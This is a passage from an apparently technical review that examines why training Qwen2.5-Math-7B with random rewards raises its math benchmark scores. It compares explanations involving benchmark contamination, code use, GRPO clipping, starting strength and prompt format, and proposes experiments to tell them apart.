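Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, more than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with the complete questions and the default prompt. On LiveMathBench, it correctly answered only 2.0% of the incomplete questions.

These results are strong evidence that the model was trained on many of the MATH-500 questions. They are also consistent with the model improving more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. But contamination alone does not explain why a model that had memorized many of the answers started at only 49.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had to learn the expected format before it could give those answers, so their explanation partly depends on the low starting score.

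MinervaMath fits the contamination explanation less well. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy changed most on this benchmark and MATH-500 after training on uninformative rewards. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the MinervaMath questions. Contamination is still possible, but the gain could have another cause.

To test the model on questions it could not have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300 others, with separate runs for 5-step and 10-step problems. The answers often had long decimals, so the true reward gave credit for being close:

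reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error / size of the right answer, 1)

If the right answer is 10 and the model gives 10.2, the reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.89. Training with this reward steadily improved the results. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on 10-step problems.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gain from random rewards disappears without contamination. But in their new test, they also replaced varied competition problems with long calculations and used different training questions. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations. New competition problems, matched to MATH-500 in difficulty, would be a better control.

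Recall and code may also be connected. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which recalled answers cannot explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the questions with a different story. Wu and colleagues found Python in some of the solutions the model wrote to incomplete questions. The model may have learned from similar worked solutions both to recall answers and to write code.

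### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of recall in the model's internal computation. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the right answers to MATH-500 fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama, both rose. Yan and colleagues take the divergence in Qwen as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised answers. But a model that gets better at a question for any reason will often give the right answer a higher probability.

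They then used activation patching, which inserts activations from the trained model into the original one. Patching the MLP blocks recovered more of the trained model's accuracy than patching attention heads. Recovery was high in layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, so they place the trigger for recall in layers 18 to 20. But recovery was also high in earlier layers, so the exact location is uncertain. Scaling the activity of selected neurons could raise or lower performance on the contaminated questions, which is better evidence that those neurons mattered.

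The main weakness is how the study identified recall. It treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A question could meet this definition because the model switched to code, finished its response or was luckier on the second attempt. The experiments may therefore have located neurons that help with any of these changes.

Accuracy rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as a clean control. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that it was learning to structure its solutions or using abilities it already had, so their own results allow for causes other than recall.

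### How random rewards can change a model

The explanations so far concern what changed in the model's answers. A separate dispute is over how random rewards could cause a consistent change at all. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

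If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. With random rewards, every response has an average advantage of zero, so training does not make right answers more probable on average.

Clipping can upset this balance. It limits how far one round of GRPO training can push a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Above the upper limit, rewards have no further effect but penalties still do, so the average push is downwards. Below the lower limit, the average push is upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot cross the upper limit, which would be 1.02, so only the upward push remains. Clipping can therefore make likely choices even more likely,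 whether they lead to code, a recalled answer or a mistake.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none of these runs reproduced the increase in code and accuracy within 650 steps. With other random seeds, accuracy without clipping rose in some runs and fell in others.

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with two other algorithms, designed to follow the average reward more faithfully than GRPO, and accuracy stayed flat. With GRPO, accuracy rose on one seed and fell on another. They also tested GRPO on a simple problem with two equally good options, and training shifted towards the option that was more likely at the start. These results support the idea that GRPO strengthens a model's existing tendencies, but they also show that a single run is weak evidence of an average gain.

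Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too weak to explain the gain. They calculated an upper bound on its effect and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their experiments, clipping lowered the model's entropy, making its answers more predictable, but lower entropy did not reliably raise accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contradicts the view that only contaminated Qwen models benefit.

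Chen and colleagues instead emphasise the model's starting strength, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that surprising results like these depend on whether the model is already strong at the task. But random rewards also penalise right answers, so having few wrong answers better explains why training does little harm than why it produces a large gain.

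The gain also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics questions or 10,000 varied chat prompts. The mathematics questions raised its accuracy, while the chat prompts barely helped on MATH and lowered accuracy on AMC. When they trained an OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics questions, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%, but its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points.

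Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training strengthens a model's existing habits, which helps only if those habits are good. The two sets of prompts differed in number as well as subject, so repetition may also have contributed. Starting strength is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an OLMo 3 model with 86% accuracy got much worse.

### Gains on newly generated problems

Recent experiments weaken the case that contamination fully explains the gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems and copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of training. For the copy saved at the end of ordinary pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points from a starting level of 2.5%. For a copy saved after a little more training on a curated mixture of data, the average gain was 26.8 points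 from a starting level of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs from this later copy reached 59.0% to 77.5%.

The effect varied across twelve copies from the later stage, with average changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Only three gained more than 10 points on average. But recalled test answers cannot explain any large gain on problems that a program had just generated.

Mao and colleagues also trained the earlier and later copies on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. On responses written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. On responses written by the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both copies, so it cannot explain why the later one gained more.

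In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and write the answer in a set format, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned mathematics from meaningless questions, so in the successful runs it probably became better at responding to the instruction. The researchers acknowledge that it may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

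These results come from different models and easier problems, so they do not rule out recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they show that random rewards can produce large gains without recall.

### What would separate the explanations

Shao and colleagues have changed their emphasis since 2025. In their February 2026 revision, they lead with clipping and present code as a case study of a habit that clipping can strengthen. They also state that large gains from random rewards need not reflect improved capability. The revision does not withdraw the original claim, since they had already called code an incomplete explanation in the first version, and they still identify clipping as the cause despite the objection Chen and colleagues raised two months before the revision. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts,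 models and clipping settings.

The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored below its ability with the default prompt, and training brought out answers the model could already produce with other prompts. More frequent use of code probably contributed, and familiarity with the questions probably made the gain on MATH-500 larger. Clipping could have caused any of these changes, so it is compatible with the other explanations.

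A better experiment would train several copies of the model with random rewards, using different seeds, and compare them with the original on MATH-500 and on new problems of equal difficulty. All the models would answer under the default prompt, under a better prompt chosen on separate questions, and with code either required or forbidden. If the gain came from a low starting score, it should mostly disappear under the better prompt. If it came from recall, it should be much larger on MATH-500 than on the new problems. If it came from using code more often, it should shrink when all the models have to use code.

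The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control for other studies. On MATH-500, training with true rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random rewards, so most of that gain is not evidence that the model learned from correct feedback.

| Explanation | Observations it predicts | What it leaves unexplained | Experiment that would test it |
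|---|---|---|---|
| More solutions written as code | Code use and accuracy rise together; a Python prompt raises the score | Responses without code also became much more accurate | Require code from both versions, then forbid it |
| Recalled test answers | Qwen completes MATH-500 questions; it gains less on AIME 2025 | Large gains on MinervaMath, and on new problems in OLMo-2 | Compare the gains on MATH-500 and on new problems of equal difficulty |
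| Clipping strengthens likely behaviour | Gains depend on the algorithm, the model and the training questions | Whether the effect is large enough, and which behaviour raised the score | Train many copies with and without clipping and compare the average gains |
| Answers moved into the box | Rewarding a filled box raises the score | Models mostly boxed their MATH-500 answers before training | Regrade the saved responses with a program that also reads answers in the text |
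| Low starting score | Placeholder text raises the score to 68.8% without training | Why training on random rewards raised accuracy in Qwen but not in most other models | Test both versions with the same set of better prompts |
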